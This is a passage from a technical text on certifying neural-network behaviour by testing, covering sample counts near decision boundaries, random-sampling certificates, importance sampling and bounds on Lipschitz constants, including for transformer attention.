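The number of cells also depends on the volume of each shell. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, assume that the inputs with |m(x)| ≤ a have a volume at most proportional to a, for small a. This describes a margin that rises steadily away from the boundary. Write the volume limit as C · a/L, where C depends on the size of the boundary and on how steeply the margin rises, and suppose it holds for every shell. Cells of side a/L that meet the shell from a to 2a lie entirely where the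 margin is at most 3a. Dividing the volume of that set by the volume of one cell gives at most

3C · (L/a)^(d−1)

cells. The innermost shell, with a = τ, needs the most. Each later shell needs fewer by a factor of 2^(d−1), which is 512 for ten inputs, so the outer shells add almost nothing. A tester who doesn't know where the boundary lies will also place tests inside the band, but their number is of the same order. The total is of order (L/τ)^(d−1), one power less than the uniform grid.

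For L/τ = 20 and d = 10, the power falls from 20^10, about 10^13, to 20^9, about 5 × 10^11. The constant in the bound offsets much of this reduction. If the boundary is a flat sheet facing one side of the cube and the margin rises at the full rate L, then C is 2, and the bound for the innermost shell is about 3 × 10^12. At a billion tests per second, that shell takes about fifty minutes, compared with nearly three hours for the grid. The reduction grows as the band narrows. With L/τ = 2,000, the count is more than 300 times smaller than the grid's. For the 784-pixel image with L/τ = 20, removing one power reduces 10^1020 only to about 10^1019.

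Around a sharp peak, each shell takes about the same number of tests, and Bachoc and colleagues count these shells in a similar way. A decision boundary is a surface, so the shells near it contain far more cells to test than the shells further out. But if the model has only one input, the boundary is a set of points, and the total number of tests grows only as log(L/τ), as in bisection.

### Flat margins

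The saving shrinks or disappears if the margin stays small over a large part of the region. If the margin grows as L times the square of the distance from a flat boundary, and L/τ = 20, the band extends 0.22 on each side and fills 45% of the cube, compared with 10% for a margin that rises at the full rate. The number of tests then grows as (L/τ)^(d−1/2), so half of the reduction in the exponent is lost. If the margin lies between τ and 2τ on half of the region, the innermost shell fills that half, and the tester needs at least half of the uniform grid. A margin of exactly zero on a large region is just as bad, because the tester has to rule out a bump higher than τ everywhere in it.

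Croci and colleagues suggest that their volume assumption holds for any Lipschitz function whose boundary consists of finitely many smooth pieces. The squared distance is a counterexample, because its boundary is flat but its band is too thick. So besides a smooth boundary, the tester needs evidence that the margin grows from zero at a definite rate away from the boundary.

### How large a boundary is

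The one-power saving is also close to the best possible. In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) study how many tests it takes to locate the set where an unknown function equals a given value. If the function is a classifier's margin and the value is zero, this set is the decision boundary. They prove that if the function is continuous and goes both above and below the value, the set's packing number at separation r is at least a constant times (1/r)^(d−1).

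The proof uses two small balls of equal size, one where the margin is negative throughout and one where it is positive throughout. A flat (d − 1)-dimensional disc through the centre of the negative ball, perpendicular to the line between the two centres, has room for about (1/r)^(d−1) points more than r apart. Parallel segments connect these points to the matching points in the positive ball. The margin changes sign along every segment, so each one contains a boundary input, and these inputs are also more than r apart because the segments are parallel.

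This limits how much label tests can reduce the sample size. If L is at least twice the margin's true constant, a test's label radius is at most half its distance from the boundary, so a ball that reaches an input at distance u from the boundary has radius at most u. When the margin rises steadily away from the boundary, the inputs just outside the band lie at a distance proportional to τ/L, so only small balls can reach them. These inputs also form a (d − 1)-dimensional surface, and covering it takes on the order of (L/τ)^(d−1) balls.

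### The Bisect and Approximate algorithm

To locate the boundary, Bachoc and colleagues look for a set S that contains it and lies inside the band |m(x)| ≤ τ. (They write the half-width as ε.) Their method, Bisect and Approximate, repeatedly cuts the cube into smaller cells and throws away those that can't contain the boundary. It uses two numbers, b and β, that describe how well a simple function can imitate the margin inside a cell. For a classifier's margin, it runs as follows:

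1. Start with the whole cube as the only surviving cell.
2. Cut every surviving cell into 2^d equal cubes.
3. Test the model at k chosen inputs in each new cube.
4. From those results, build a simple function g that differs from the margin by at most b · (side)^β anywhere in the cube.
5. Keep the cube if g comes within b · (side)^β of zero somewhere in it, and discard it otherwise.
6. Output all inputs in the surviving cubes where g is within b · (side)^β of zero, then return to step 2.

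The output always contains the boundary, because the margin is zero at a boundary input, so g is at most b · (side)^β in size there and step 5 keeps the cube. The output also stays close to the boundary. At any input in it, g is at most b · (side)^β in size and the margin differs from g by at most the same amount, so the margin is at most 2b · (side)^β. The tester can stop once this bound is no more than τ.

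For Lipschitz functions, the algorithm tests only the centre of each cube and takes g to be constant, with b = L and β = 1. With L/τ = 20, it needs six rounds. No input in a cube is further than half a side from the centre, so it is safe to keep a cube only if the margin at its centre is at most L times half a side. With this rule, which is tighter than the one in step 5, the search on the machine monitor takes the following numbers of tests.

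| Half-width of band, τ | Uniform grid | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 256 | 148 |
| 1/16 | 1,024 | 332 |
| 1/32 | 4,096 | 708 |
| 1/64 | 16,384 | 1,468 |

Each time τ halves, the grid needs four times as many tests and the search needs a little more than twice as many. This growth matches the exponents predicted by the shell count for a model with two inputs, which are 2 for the grid and 1 for the search.

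In the worst case, the algorithm does not reduce the exponent. Bachoc and colleagues prove that it needs at most on the order of (1/τ)^d tests for any Lipschitz function, and that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a better rate. The difficult function is zero everywhere, so the algorithm never discards a cube.

The constants in these results are loose. For L/τ = 20 and ten inputs, the proved upper bound is about 2 × 10^25 tests, while a uniform grid determines the labels outside the same band with 10^13. The theorems describe how the number of tests grows as the band narrows, but give little information about the number needed for a particular band.

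### Smoother and convex margins

If the gradient is also Lipschitz, the algorithm can approximate the margin more accurately by testing all 2^d corners of each cube and interpolating between them. The error then shrinks with the square of the cube's side length, so β is 2 and the worst-case rate falls to (1/τ)^(d/2). Bachoc and colleagues prove that this rate is also the best possible for its class. As with the score certificate, this result doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

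Convexity removes the problem of flat margins. Suppose the margin is a convex function whose minimum is at least Δ below zero and that is nonnegative on the surface of the cube. Along any straight line outward from the minimum, it rises by at least Δ before reaching zero, and a convex function doesn't level off once it has started to rise. Its slope where it crosses zero therefore has a positive lower bound, so the band is thin. If its gradient is also Lipschitz, the algorithm needs on the order of (1/τ)^((d−1)/2) tests, which is again the best possible rate.

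The table compares the rates for ten inputs when the tester makes the band 100 times narrower.

| What the tester assumes about the margin | Growth in tests | Factor for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | (1/τ)^d | 10^20 |
| Lipschitz, rising steadily from the boundary | (1/τ)^(d−1) | 10^18 |
| Lipschitz gradient | (1/τ)^(d/2) | 10^10 |
| Lipschitz gradient and convex, as above | (1/τ)^((d−1)/2) | 10^9 |

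Smoothness matters far more than the shape of the boundary. But a trained network's margin is rarely convex, and the tests can't confirm any of these properties, so the tester would have to establish them separately.

When measurements are noisy, concentrating on the boundary reduces the number of repeated measurements as well as the number of cells. Croci and colleagues refine a cell when the estimated function comes close to zero there relative to the error expected for a cell of that size. They also measure more precisely in smaller cells, so the measurements that take the most work are mostly near the boundary. If the noise has finite variance and the interpolation error shrinks with the square of the cell size, the expected work to reach accuracy ε is lower than for a non-adaptive scheme by a factor of order (1/ε)^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 180 when ε = 0.001.

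### When the tester sees only labels

All of these methods use the model's scores, but many deployed models return only a label. A Lipschitz constant for the hidden score is useless for such models, because dividing every score by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any label. A small constant therefore doesn't restrict the shape of the boundary, and the tester needs an assumption about that shape instead.

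Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, ask when a bounded number of label queries is enough to certify a model. Their certifier is given the family of classifiers the model belongs to and a random sample of inputs. It must estimate how often the model mislabels an input or changes its label within a fixed neighbourhood of that input. The sample size is routine to calculate and is on the order of 10,000 inputs for an accuracy of 0.01. The hard part is deciding, for each sampled input, whether the boundary passes through its neighbourhood.

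The number of queries needed to certify a model near its decision boundary depends on the neighbourhood's shape. For classifiers with two inputs and a straight-line boundary, four queries at the corners are enough to certify a diamond-shaped neighbourhood, because a line that cuts off any part of the diamond also cuts off a corner. If the neighbourhood is a disc, the line can cut off a thin sliver between any two queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no deterministic certifier with a bounded number of queries can certify the disc, but they leave open whether a randomised one can.

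The corner argument also holds for flat boundaries in higher dimensions, but the number of corners depends on the distance measure. In ten dimensions, the counterpart of the diamond has 20 corners, while a cube, the neighbourhood under the largest-coordinate distance, has 1,024. For the 784-pixel image, the diamond's counterpart has 1,568 corners and the cube's has about 10^236.

A small tolerance makes the disc tractable. Suppose the certifier must report a boundary that comes within distance 1 of the input, must not report one that stays further away than 1 + γ, and may give either answer in between. A regular polygon fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ, and querying its corners is enough. The number of corners grows as 1/√γ, so a tolerance of 1% takes 23 queries per input, and a tolerance 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many. The tolerance has the same role as the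 band around the boundary, but is measured in distance between inputs instead of margin.

Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set as a set of queries that always determines whether the model can be certified at an input. They prove that a finite witness set exists if the classifiers in the family can cut only finitely many smallest pieces from the neighbourhood, since one query in each piece is enough. For the diamond, those pieces are the four corners. For the disc, every point on the circle is a smallest piece, because a line can touch the disc at that point alone.

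Tolerance doesn't make every family certifiable. One exception is the family of classifiers that give one label to a single point and the other label to every other input. This family has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest value above zero. VC dimension is a standard measure of complexity, defined as the largest number of inputs that a family can label in every possible combination. Despite this low complexity, no certifier can succeed with finitely many queries, because the special point can lie at any input the certifier didn't query, inside the neighbourhood or far outside it.

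## When tests are drawn at random

The counts so far assume that the tester chooses every test. Often, though, the tests are inputs from users or sensors, or states that a simulator passes through on random runs, and the tester controls only how many there are. Random tests can still form a cover, but more are needed, and how many depends on how often the distribution produces each kind of input.

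### Covering a region by chance

Divide the region into K cells, each with a diameter of at most ρ and each equally likely to receive a draw. If every cell contains a test, every input lies within ρ of the test in its own cell, so the tests form a cover of radius ρ. One draw misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/K, so M independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^M, which is at most e^(−M/K). The probability that at least one of the K cells stays empty is therefore at most K · e^(−M/K). This is no more than δ when

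M ≥ K ln(K/δ).

In the running example, ρ is 0.025. A chosen test sits at the centre of its cell, so the cell can be 0.05 wide, but a random test may land in a corner, so its cell can be only 0.025 wide. For random tests, the unit square therefore has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is about 16,600 draws, compared with 400 chosen tests. With ten inputs, the bound is about 4 × 10^17 draws, compared with 10^13 chosen tests.

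The logarithm arises because the last few empty cells take many draws to fill. After 1,600 draws on the square, about 590 cells are still empty, and most of the remaining 15,000 draws land in cells that already hold a test. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, show that the expected covering radius of N points drawn uniformly at random exceeds the best possible one by a factor of order (log N)^(1/d). Reaching the same radius therefore takes about log N times as many points, apart from constants that depend on the dimension d.

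A tester who checks only one model, fixed in advance, needs fewer draws. A cover works for every Lipschitz deviation at once, even that of a model someone selects after seeing the tests. Suppose the fixed model's deviation exceeds 0.1 at some input. It then exceeds 0.05 at every input within 0.025. Even in a corner of the square, those inputs have an area of 1/1,600, so each draw lands among them with at least that probability. About 4,800 draws will therefore reveal a deviation above 0.05 with 95% confidence. In d dimensions the count is 40^d · ln(1/δ), which still grows exponentially with d.

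### When the distribution avoids the boundary

Uneven distributions make the cover much harder to obtain. If cell i has probability qᵢ, the chance that some cell stays empty is at most the sum of (1 − qᵢ)^M over all cells, and the rarest cells dominate that sum.

Suppose the machine in the running example is nearly always either clearly healthy or clearly faulty. Of the 1,600 cells, 340 overlap the band where the margin is at most 0.1 in size. If these cells share a total probability of 0.001 equally, the tester needs about 3 million draws to hit all of them with 95% confidence. The 16,600 draws that were enough for the even distribution would put only about 17 tests in the band. If the band's probability is 10^−6, the tester needs about 3 billion draws. By the shell argument in the previous section, most of the tests belong close to the boundary, where a distribution like this one supplies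 the fewest.

If the distribution never produces some of the inputs, no number of draws is enough. Reznikov and Saff illustrate this with a region made of the interval from 0 to 1 and the isolated point 2. If all draws come from the interval, the point 2 is always at least 1 away from every test. Giving that point any positive probability restores the usual rate in the long run, but a tester still has to wait for a draw to hit it.

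### What random runs certify about a simulator

Aguilar Martín applies these ideas to simulators that a language model writes as programs and a planner uses to choose actions. An acceptance test compares the program with the true system on 40 random runs of 80 steps each, and accepts the program if every prediction is correct to within ε.

The analysis starts from the smallest region that a disagreement can occupy. Suppose that two models, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, differ by H at some input. By the argument that ruled out isolated spikes, their deviation stays above ε at every input closer than (H − ε)/(2L). Under the largest-coordinate distance these inputs form a cube with volume

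((H − ε)/L)^d.

If the disagreement lies at the edge of the region, part of the cube falls outside. In the worst case, at a corner, only 2^−d of the cube's volume remains inside. With H = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the full cube has a volume of 0.16 for two inputs, about 10^−4 for ten and about 10^−312 for the 784-pixel image. A smooth model with many inputs can therefore have a large error confined to a tiny region. A little extra steepness can shrink that region much further. With ten inputs, doubling L reduces the minimum volume about a thousandfold.

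The coverage certificate is the random version of the covering bound. If the visited states form a cover of radius ρ and every prediction passes, the two models differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere in the covered region. Aguilar Martín calculates this bound for a simulated cart on a track. The inputs are the cart's position, its velocity and the planner's action. The covered region is what the cart can reach in one step, with positions within about half a unit of the centre and speeds of at most 0.3.

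Taking one state from each of the 40 runs gives 40 independent tests. These are enough to cover 8 equally likely cells, with a 3.8% chance that one stays empty, but not 9, where the chance is 8.1%. The resulting radius is 0.6. The cart's Lipschitz constant is 1.27, so with ε = 0.01, a simulator whose Lipschitz constant is no larger can be wrong by at most 0.01 + 2 × 1.27 × 0.6 ≈ 1.53. In 400 simulated repetitions of the acceptance test, at least one of the 8 cells stayed empty 4.0% of the time, close to the calculated 3.8%.

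The other steps of each run also provide evidence, but consecutive states are closely related, so counting all 3,200 steps as independent tests would overstate that evidence. Aguilar Martín therefore treats each run as a single draw and uses 20,000 simulated runs to estimate the probability that a run misses a given cell. The probability that all forty runs miss the cell is this estimate raised to the fortieth power. This method allows 36 cells and a radius of 0.363, and lowers the error limit to 0.93.

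A simulator that omits a wall on the track is wrong by 4.2 at the wall. Setting 0.01 + 2L × 0.363 equal to 4.2 gives L = 5.77, so with 95% confidence, no two models with constants up to 5.77 can pass the test and still differ by 4.2 in the covered region. Since 5.77 is about 4.5 times the cart's own constant, the test excludes a broad class of errors.

### Why the missing wall passes

In the cart experiment, a small reward lies to the left of the start and a large one to the right, behind the wall. The further away the wall is, the fewer random runs touch it. If a fraction r of runs touch the wall, the probability that all 40 random runs miss it is (1 − r)^40.

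| Position of the wall | Runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

With the wall at 8, a planner earns an average reward of 17.77 with the correct simulator and 0.02 with one that lacks the wall. The danger also arises when a language model writes the simulator. Of 40 independent samples of runs with the wall at 8, 20 contained no contact with it, and all 20 programs written from those samples lacked the wall and passed. Each program was tested on the same runs it was written from. Testing on a fresh set of 40 runs would lower the chance of missing the wall from 63%, for one set, to 40%, for both.

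The Lipschitz certificate doesn't cover the wall because the wall is a discontinuity, so no finite L is valid. As L grows, the minimum region of disagreement shrinks to nothing, and the error need not extend to any state that random runs visit. Tightening the tolerance ε doesn't help either. Aguilar Martín varied it from 10^−9 to 0.3 and found almost no change in how often random runs revealed the wall, because the simulator is exact everywhere else.

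The wall also lies outside the covered region, which ends about half a unit from the centre. In models as steep as the cart, even a smooth error of 4.2 centred at position 8 would be guaranteed to extend only 1.65 units towards that region.

The planner spends most of its time outside the region where the limit of 5.77 holds. That region lies inside a box with positions and velocities between −1 and 1, and only 1.9% of the misled planner's roughly 1.3 million simulated steps fell in the box, so the region's share is at most 1.9%. On the whole box, the 40 runs support a radius of only 1.0 and an error limit of 2.55. A planner with the correct simulator had a similar share, 2.3%, so the missing wall does not explain the mismatch. The planner simulates far ahead towards distant rewards, and random actions seldom carry the cart that far.

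### Certifying most inputs instead of all

The number of tests falls sharply if the certificate only has to cover most inputs. Suppose the inputs that violate the tolerance have a total probability greater than p. Each draw then finds a violation with probability greater than p, and N independent draws all miss with probability less than (1 − p)^N. This is at most δ when N is at least

ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/p.

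For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the exact formula gives 299 tests and the approximation gives 300. If all 299 pass, the tester has a mass certificate that violations have a probability of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the dimension or a Lipschitz constant, so the count is the same for the machine monitor and the 784-pixel image, and it also holds for discontinuous models. Raising the confidence to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) takes only 688 tests, while reducing p to 0.001 with δ still at 0.05 takes 2,995.

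The tester doesn't have to fix the tolerance beforehand. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses Samuel Wilks's 1942 result about the largest value in a random sample. In the running example, this result means that if the largest deviation in 299 draws is 0.05, then with 95% confidence the deviation exceeds 0.05 only on inputs with total probability of at most 1%. But the model must be fixed before the draws, because a model fitted to the tests would pass them however it behaved on other inputs.

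Showing that violations are rare takes far fewer tests than measuring how rare they are. In an example from *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), a method that takes the largest sampled value as its limit needs 12,510 samples to show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of outputs fall within that limit. Estimating the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.001, at the same confidence, takes 3,800,452. The first count is inversely proportional to the fraction of outputs allowed to exceed the limit, and the second to the square of the allowed error. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) wanted to check whether the violating fraction was below 10%. Simple estimation to within 0.1 percentage points would have taken over 55 million samples, so they designed a sequence of tests that can stop early when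 the fraction is clearly above or below the threshold.

A mass certificate is weak in that it allows all of the permitted violations to lie in one place. Suppose the boundary band has probability 0.005 and the model mislabels every input in it, but no others. The claim that the model mislabels at most 1% of inputs is still true, and all 299 tests would pass about 22% of the time. If the band's probability were 0.001, they would all pass about 74% of the time.

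Suppose the band has probability 0.001. To show that at most 1% of the band is wrong, the tester needs p = 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 clean tests. On average, about 300 of those tests land in the band.

The violating fraction is also a poor guide to how close the nearest violation is. Baluta and colleagues compare two classifiers around the same input. The first has a more distant nearest mislabelled input than the second, but it mislabels a larger share of the neighbourhood. An attacker who can search for the nearest mistake would prefer to attack the second, whereas random noise causes more mistakes in the first.

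### Certifying robustness away from the boundary

A random sample can support a stronger statement if each test examines a whole neighbourhood instead of a single input. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses a local robustness oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from a given input to the nearest input with a different label. The label radius |m(x)|/L from the previous section could serve as a conservative oracle, since it never exceeds that distance.

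Inputs right next to the boundary can't be robust, so Blohm and colleagues restrict the claim to inputs where the model's confidence is at least κ. They compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, a confidence of at least κ is equivalent to a margin of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) in absolute value. For κ = 0.9, this excludes inputs whose margin is less than about 2.2 in absolute value.

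The procedure reduces each sampled input to two numbers, its distance to another label and its confidence. For a required distance r and confidence κ, the counterexamples are the inputs with distance below r and confidence at least κ. On a plot of distance against confidence, they fill one corner region, however many inputs the model has. The sample must contain at least one point from every such region whose probability is at least p.

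Blohm and colleagues call a sample with this property an ε-net, where ε is the probability written here as p. Many authors also use "ε-net" for a cover, which must have a point near every input, including the improbable ones. Reznikov and Saff define both kinds of set and compare their sizes on a d-dimensional sphere. The smallest cover of radius ε has on the order of (1/ε)^d points, while a set with a point in every ball of probability ε needs only on the order of 1/ε.

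A standard argument with an imaginary second sample gives the sample size. Draw s inputs, and suppose that some corner region of probability p contains none of them. A second sample of the same size would probably have at least sp/2 points in that region. But if the 2s points are split at random into two halves, the chance that all of these points fall in the second half is at most 2^(−sp/2). The 2s points can distinguish at most (2s)² different corner regions, because the family of regions has VC dimension 2. Multiplying the two quantities and correcting for the word "probably" gives the condition

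s ≥ (2/(p ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sp/8))].

For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, this gives 989,534 samples. A single claim, fixed in advance, would need about 53,000. The larger sample supports every combination of distance and confidence at once, so the tester can choose one after seeing the results.

The guarantee so far limits how often an input is both confident and not robust. To limit the share of confident inputs that are not robust, Blohm and colleagues divide p by a lower limit on the probability of a confident input, which they estimate from the same sample. If p is 0.0001 and the lower limit is 0.01, that share is guaranteed to be below 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. Both limits hold together with 99% confidence. As in the band calculation above, a claim about a rare group of inputs requires a much larger overall sample.

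They tested the method on 40 image classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. One oracle was an attack that follows the model's gradient to search for a nearby input with another label. The attack may miss the nearest such input, so a certificate based on it limits only how often this attack would succeed. The other oracle, auto_LiRPA, computes a distance within which the label provably stays the same. It takes longer, so they used 31,635 samples and accepted a weaker limit of 5%. Each certification took between 12 seconds and about five hours.

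In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. The authors trace many of the 19 exceptions to particular splits of the data. After they excluded those splits, 5 of the remaining 180 runs still failed, or 2.8%, compared with the intended 1%. One likely cause is that the samples were existing images with random noise added, so they didn't follow the same distribution as the test images.

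Blohm and colleagues also prove how much such a difference matters. If no event's probability differs by more than t between the sampling distribution and the real one, the limit becomes (p + t)/(p_min − t), where p_min is the lower limit on the probability of a confident input. With p = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a t of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and a t of about 0.005 or more raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nobody knows t for natural images, so the test results are better evidence that the method works in practice than the theorem is.

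### Sampling inside the band

The simplest way to test more inputs near the boundary is to draw inputs as usual, run the model on each, and keep only those whose margin is at most τ in absolute value. If 299 of the kept inputs all pass, then with 95% confidence, violations make up at most 1% of the band's probability.

When the band has probability 0.001, collecting 299 inputs from it takes about 299,000 draws, but the tester needs to compare the model with its reference only 299 times. The saving is large if the reference is a physical experiment or an expert's judgement, and small if it is another network of similar size. The method also requires access to the model's scores and a supply of realistic inputs.

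Importance sampling also reduces the number of draws. The tester draws from a distribution that produces inputs in the band more often, then weights each result by the ratio of the original probability to the new one. If the new distribution almost never produces some inputs, their weights become so large that a single result can dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) avoids this with a mixture that always includes the original distribution. If half the draws come from the original distribution and half from the band, no weight exceeds 2. For a band of probability 0.001, 299 clean draws from this mixture limit the probability of violations inside the band to about 0.00002, or 2% of the band. Outside the band, they limit violations only to about 2% of all inputs, so the tester gives up some assurance there.

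This requires a way of generating inputs in the band with known probabilities, which is easy for the machine monitor but difficult for images. Multilevel splitting instead reaches the band in stages. It estimates how often the margin is below 0.8, then how often it is below 0.4 among those inputs, and so on, and multiplies the results. *SCARCE* (2026) objects that such methods need a number that measures how close an input is to failure, and that designing one requires detailed knowledge of where failures lie. For errors near a decision boundary, the size of the margin is a natural choice for this number.

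The new distribution must also cover every region where failures can occur, as *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states. Methods that learn where to sample can violate this condition without any visible sign. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, where adaptive methods easily overlook the third and report a biased failure probability. A boundary with several separate pieces could cause the same error. Keeping the original distribution in the mixture protects against this only to the extent that draws from it would find the missing piece.

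To certify a model, even a method that reaches every failure must provide a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, not just an estimate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) warns against stopping when the estimate appears to settle. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed the sample size beforehand, so a tester who wants to stop early needs an interval that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

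None of these methods would direct tests to the missing wall in the cart experiment. The simulator without the wall predicts smooth motion through that position, so its output has no boundary there and the tester has no band to sample.

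## Where the Lipschitz constant comes from, and what has been certified with it

Every worst-case certificate so far has taken the Lipschitz constant as given, but the tester has to obtain it. A loose constant requires many more tests, because doubling Λ multiplies their number by 2^d. With ten inputs, a bound 100 times larger than the true constant would multiply the number of tests by 10^20.

### Multiplying the layers

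The Lipschitz constant of a simple network that applies its layers one after another is at most the product of the layers' constants. For Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The activation functions between the linear layers have fixed constants, which Luo and colleagues list as 1 for ReLU, about 1.13 for GELU and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Earlier papers had used 1 for the sigmoid, and correcting this reduces the product for a network with ten sigmoid layers by a factor of about a million.

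The product is easy to compute and always valid, but it can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second layer halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the network returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. With ten inputs, using 4 instead of 1 would multiply the number of tests by 4^10, about a million.

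Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to the output of its layers. The Lipschitz constant of such a block is at most 1 plus the constant of those layers. If the layers have a constant of 1, the bound for each block is 2, and the bound for twenty blocks in a row is 2^20, again about a million.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that programs approximate even a single matrix's spectral norm iteratively, and that the common method, power iteration, approaches it from below. A certificate needs a method that approaches it from above, such as Gram iteration.

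### Tighter bounds and local bounds

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes, so tighter methods also compute only an upper bound. Several of them do this by solving one optimisation problem over all the layers. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU unit is always between 0 and 1. It finds a constant that holds for every function satisfying such limits, including the network. The result can be much smaller than the product of the norms, but the optimisation problem grows with the number of units.

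A local bound is valid only in part of the input space. Many ReLU units stay off throughout a small region, so they add nothing to the slope there. A tester can split the input space into parts and use a separate constant in each. Suppose the deviation has a constant of 2 in a slab that fills a tenth of the ten-dimensional cube, and a constant of 0.2 everywhere else. In the running example, the slab needs about 10^12 tests and the rest of the cube needs 1,024. The total falls only to a tenth of the original 10^13, because the slab still requires a dense grid.

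A local Lipschitz constant can certify a label only within the region where the constant holds. If the margin at an input is 0.6 and a constant of 2 holds only within distance 0.2, dividing the margin by the constant gives a label radius of 0.3, but the label is guaranteed only up to 0.2.

### Networks built to have a known constant

Instead of measuring a finished network, its designers can fix the constant in advance. Most designs use layers with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector and therefore has this property. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of keeping weight matrices orthogonal during training:

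- A penalty in the training objective pushes each matrix towards orthogonality. It gets close without reaching it exactly, so the tester still has to bound the final norms.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, whatever values the parameters take. The program has to evaluate the formula throughout training.
- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the constraint holds after every step.

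A small Lipschitz constant doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two simple networks to classify small colour photographs. Both were right about 45% of the time, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. For images with 3,072 input values, a reduction of this size divides the covering count by more than 10^8,000 but still leaves far too many points to test.

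Rescaling the scores to lower the Lipschitz constant doesn't make labels easier to certify, because the margins shrink by the same factor. When a model is compared with a reference, the tester can't rescale only one of them. Suppose the reference rises by 3 per unit of distance along a line segment of length D, while the tested model can rise by at most 1. The difference between their scores changes by at least 2D over the segment, so they differ by at least D at one end. With a tolerance of 0.1, the tested model fails if D is greater than 0.1.

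### Why sampled slopes are not enough

A physical system has no weight matrices, so engineers often estimate its Lipschitz constant from data. They take many pairs of inputs, divide the difference in output by the distance between the inputs, and keep the largest ratio. No ratio can exceed the true constant, so the largest is a lower bound, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

Estimating the constant from measured slopes can fail badly, as the bump function used to prove the covering bound shows. The function returns the same value at every test, so every measured slope is zero. With an estimated constant of zero, the covering formula requires only one test, and a model that breaks the tolerance is certified. The cart experiment has the same problem, because random runs that never touch the wall yield only the small slopes found on the open track.

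A tester can underestimate the constant even when the function has no hidden bumps. The sum of ten inputs has a constant of 10 under the largest-coordinate distance, but the slope between two random inputs averages only about 1.4. The slope reaches 10 only if all ten coordinates differ by the same amount in the same direction. A tester who estimates 5 from many pairs will space the tests twice as far apart as the certificate allows. In the running example, the deviation could then reach 0.15 between tests even if it is 0.05 at every test. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor makes this error less likely, but the tester can't confirm from the samples that the factor is large enough.

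### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, raise a further difficulty. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens, so the input affects both the vectors in the average and their weights, and the two effects multiply.

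Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values x, r and −r, and all the layer's own weights equal 1. Near x = 0, the output for the first token rises by (2r² + 1)/3 per unit of x. This slope is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

If the token vectors have a limited length, a constant does exist. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, restate a bound that Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 for a layer with one set of attention weights. For n tokens of length at most r,

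L ≤ √3 · ‖W_v‖ · √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

Here W_v is the matrix that produces the vectors in the average, A is the combined matrix behind the dot products, and the double bars denote the spectral norm. The bound grows as the square root of the sequence length. With both norms and r equal to 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. Castin and colleagues also proved that the Lipschitz constant itself grows at this rate up to a sequence length that increases exponentially with r².

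Another bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it grows exponentially with r². For r = 1 it is about 30. Meyer and colleagues report that the longest token vectors in BERT-base, a language model from 2018, have a length of about 30. With r = 30 and both norms still equal to 1, this bound is about 10^785, while the square-root bound for 100 tokens is about 31,000. If twelve layers each had a constant of 31,000, the product would be about 10^54.

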